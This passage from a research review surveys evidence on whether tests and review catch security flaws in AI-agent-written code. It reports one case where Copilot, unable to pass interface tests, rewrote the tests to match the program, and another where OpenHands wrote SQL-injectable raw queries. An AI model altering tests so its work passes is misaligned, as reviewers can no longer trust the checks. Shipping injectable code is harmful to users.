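None of these field studies shows whether vulnerable changes pass a project's tests less often than other changes. Code in use therefore offers almost no direct evidence on how well functional tests filter out security flaws.

Accepted code may not have passed its automated checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined these checks on 6,337 accepted agent pull requests. In each one, the developer who assigned the task also merged the result.

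| Developer who merged the change | Pull requests | All checks succeeded | Failure recorded | No checks ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core member of the project | 1,018 | 51.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Peripheral contributor | 5,319 | 43.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, and the study doesn't explain the remainder. A failed check can also be trivial, such as one for code formatting, and a change to documentation may need no tests. In one of the more serious failures, Copilot repeatedly failed to get a set of interface tests to pass, then changed the tests to match what the program did. The developer accepted the result with two other checks still failing.

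A test suite can also pass without running the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran almost none of the agent-written Python code. Tests that the agent adds can fill the gap, though the study found that error-handling code remained a weak spot. Reviewers don't seem to insist on such tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found largely similar merge rates for agent pull requests with and without tests.

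There is little sign in this evidence that human review catches what the tests miss. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied "silent" agent pull requests, which people accepted or rejected without discussion. A change's effect on the number of vulnerabilities made no difference to whether people accepted it. This finding is weaker than it sounds because 98.53% of the changes had no net effect on that number, which left few cases in which reviewers had a flaw to notice.

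### Patches that passed SWE-bench's tests

Test results are known for patches written for SWE-bench, although the patches were not necessarily used. Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, used SonarQube, a static analyser, to scan ten leading agents' passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. SonarQube detected no new vulnerabilities in most agents' patches. But the tests may not have covered all of the agents' changes. The top-ranked agent, Gru, changed exactly the same files as the developers in 87% of its passing patches, but exactly the same functions in only 24%.

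In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) used CodeQL to scan code before and after applying each of 453 patches that had passed their tests. For both Anthropic and DeepSeek, they compared an older model with a newer one on tasks that both had solved. The newer models solved more problems overall, but on most of the shared tasks the two patches changed the number of CodeQL findings by the same amount, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

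Both experiments scanned only passing patches, so they can't show whether failing ones were worse. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) included all patches, whether or not they passed, and kept a warning only if at least two of three scanners had flagged the same file and a manual inspection then confirmed the flaw.

| Author of the patches | Problems | Problems with a confirmed new flaw |
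|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 131 (0.6%) |
| Developers, same problems | 21,294 | 12 (0.06%) |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 11 (0.5%) |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 (0.2%) |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 (0.1%) |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 (0.1%) |
| Developers, same problems as the four agents | 2,294 | 2 (0.1%) |

Llama, an older model without an agent's tools, did far worse than the developers. The agents' numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Sajadi and colleagues also checked 60 warnings that their filter had discarded because only one scanner raised them. Six correctly identified insecure code, four of them in developers' patches, so the filter may make the developers look somewhat better than they were.

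The agents solved between 22% and 34% of the problems, so most of their patches would have failed the tests. The published counts don't separate the flaws by test result. Matching the flaws to the benchmark's results would show how many of the vulnerable patches passed, but with so few flaws per agent, the answer would be imprecise.

One of OpenHands' patches was for a bug in the web framework Django, which produced invalid SQL commands when it checked certain rules about the data. Django's developers removed the part of the expression that caused the error. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's usual protections and wrote raw SQL with field names inserted directly into it. This could fix the reported error, but it also allows SQL injection if an attacker can influence those names.

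### Undisclosed AI use, and changes in who looks for flaws

Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code are distorted when AI wrote some of the code labelled human. Suppose 6% of AI-written changes and 2% of human ones are vulnerable, but AI wrote half of the changes labelled human. The measured rate for that group will be 4%, so AI-written changes will look 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable as human ones, rather than three times. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, work on detecting agents' commits that carry no signature. A detector can reduce this problem, but its mistakes also put some changes in the wrong group.

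Totals are even harder to interpret. If AI halves the share of vulnerable changes but developers make three times as many changes, the number of new flaws rises by 50%. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, AI companies began using such models to search important software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in July, five times the monthly record before the announcement. The tracker's 78 cases predate this search, but any count from later in 2026 would reflect it.

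Auditing whole applications avoids relying on already published flaws. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used several AI agents to audit the code of vibe-coded applications, then removed duplicate findings and validated the rest. Finding out how many of the flaws in such an audit are due to AI would require auditing human-written applications of similar size and purpose in the same way.

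### Low rates per change and high rates on benchmarks

In Endor Labs' runs of SusVibes, the best agents left a vulnerability in more than half of their working solutions, while the scanners flagged between 3% and 15% of accepted or proposed code in ordinary projects. The rates differ partly because SusVibes uses only features that people once implemented insecurely, whereas ordinary changes include documentation, tests and small repairs. The scanners also miss some flaws, such as those that let an attacker forge a log entry. Still, the figures from ordinary projects suggest that the benchmark rates are far too high to apply to the average change.

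Most projects can be vulnerable even if few changes introduce a flaw. If each change had an independent 3% chance of introducing a flaw, and nobody repaired any, a project would have a 95% chance of containing at least one after 100 changes.
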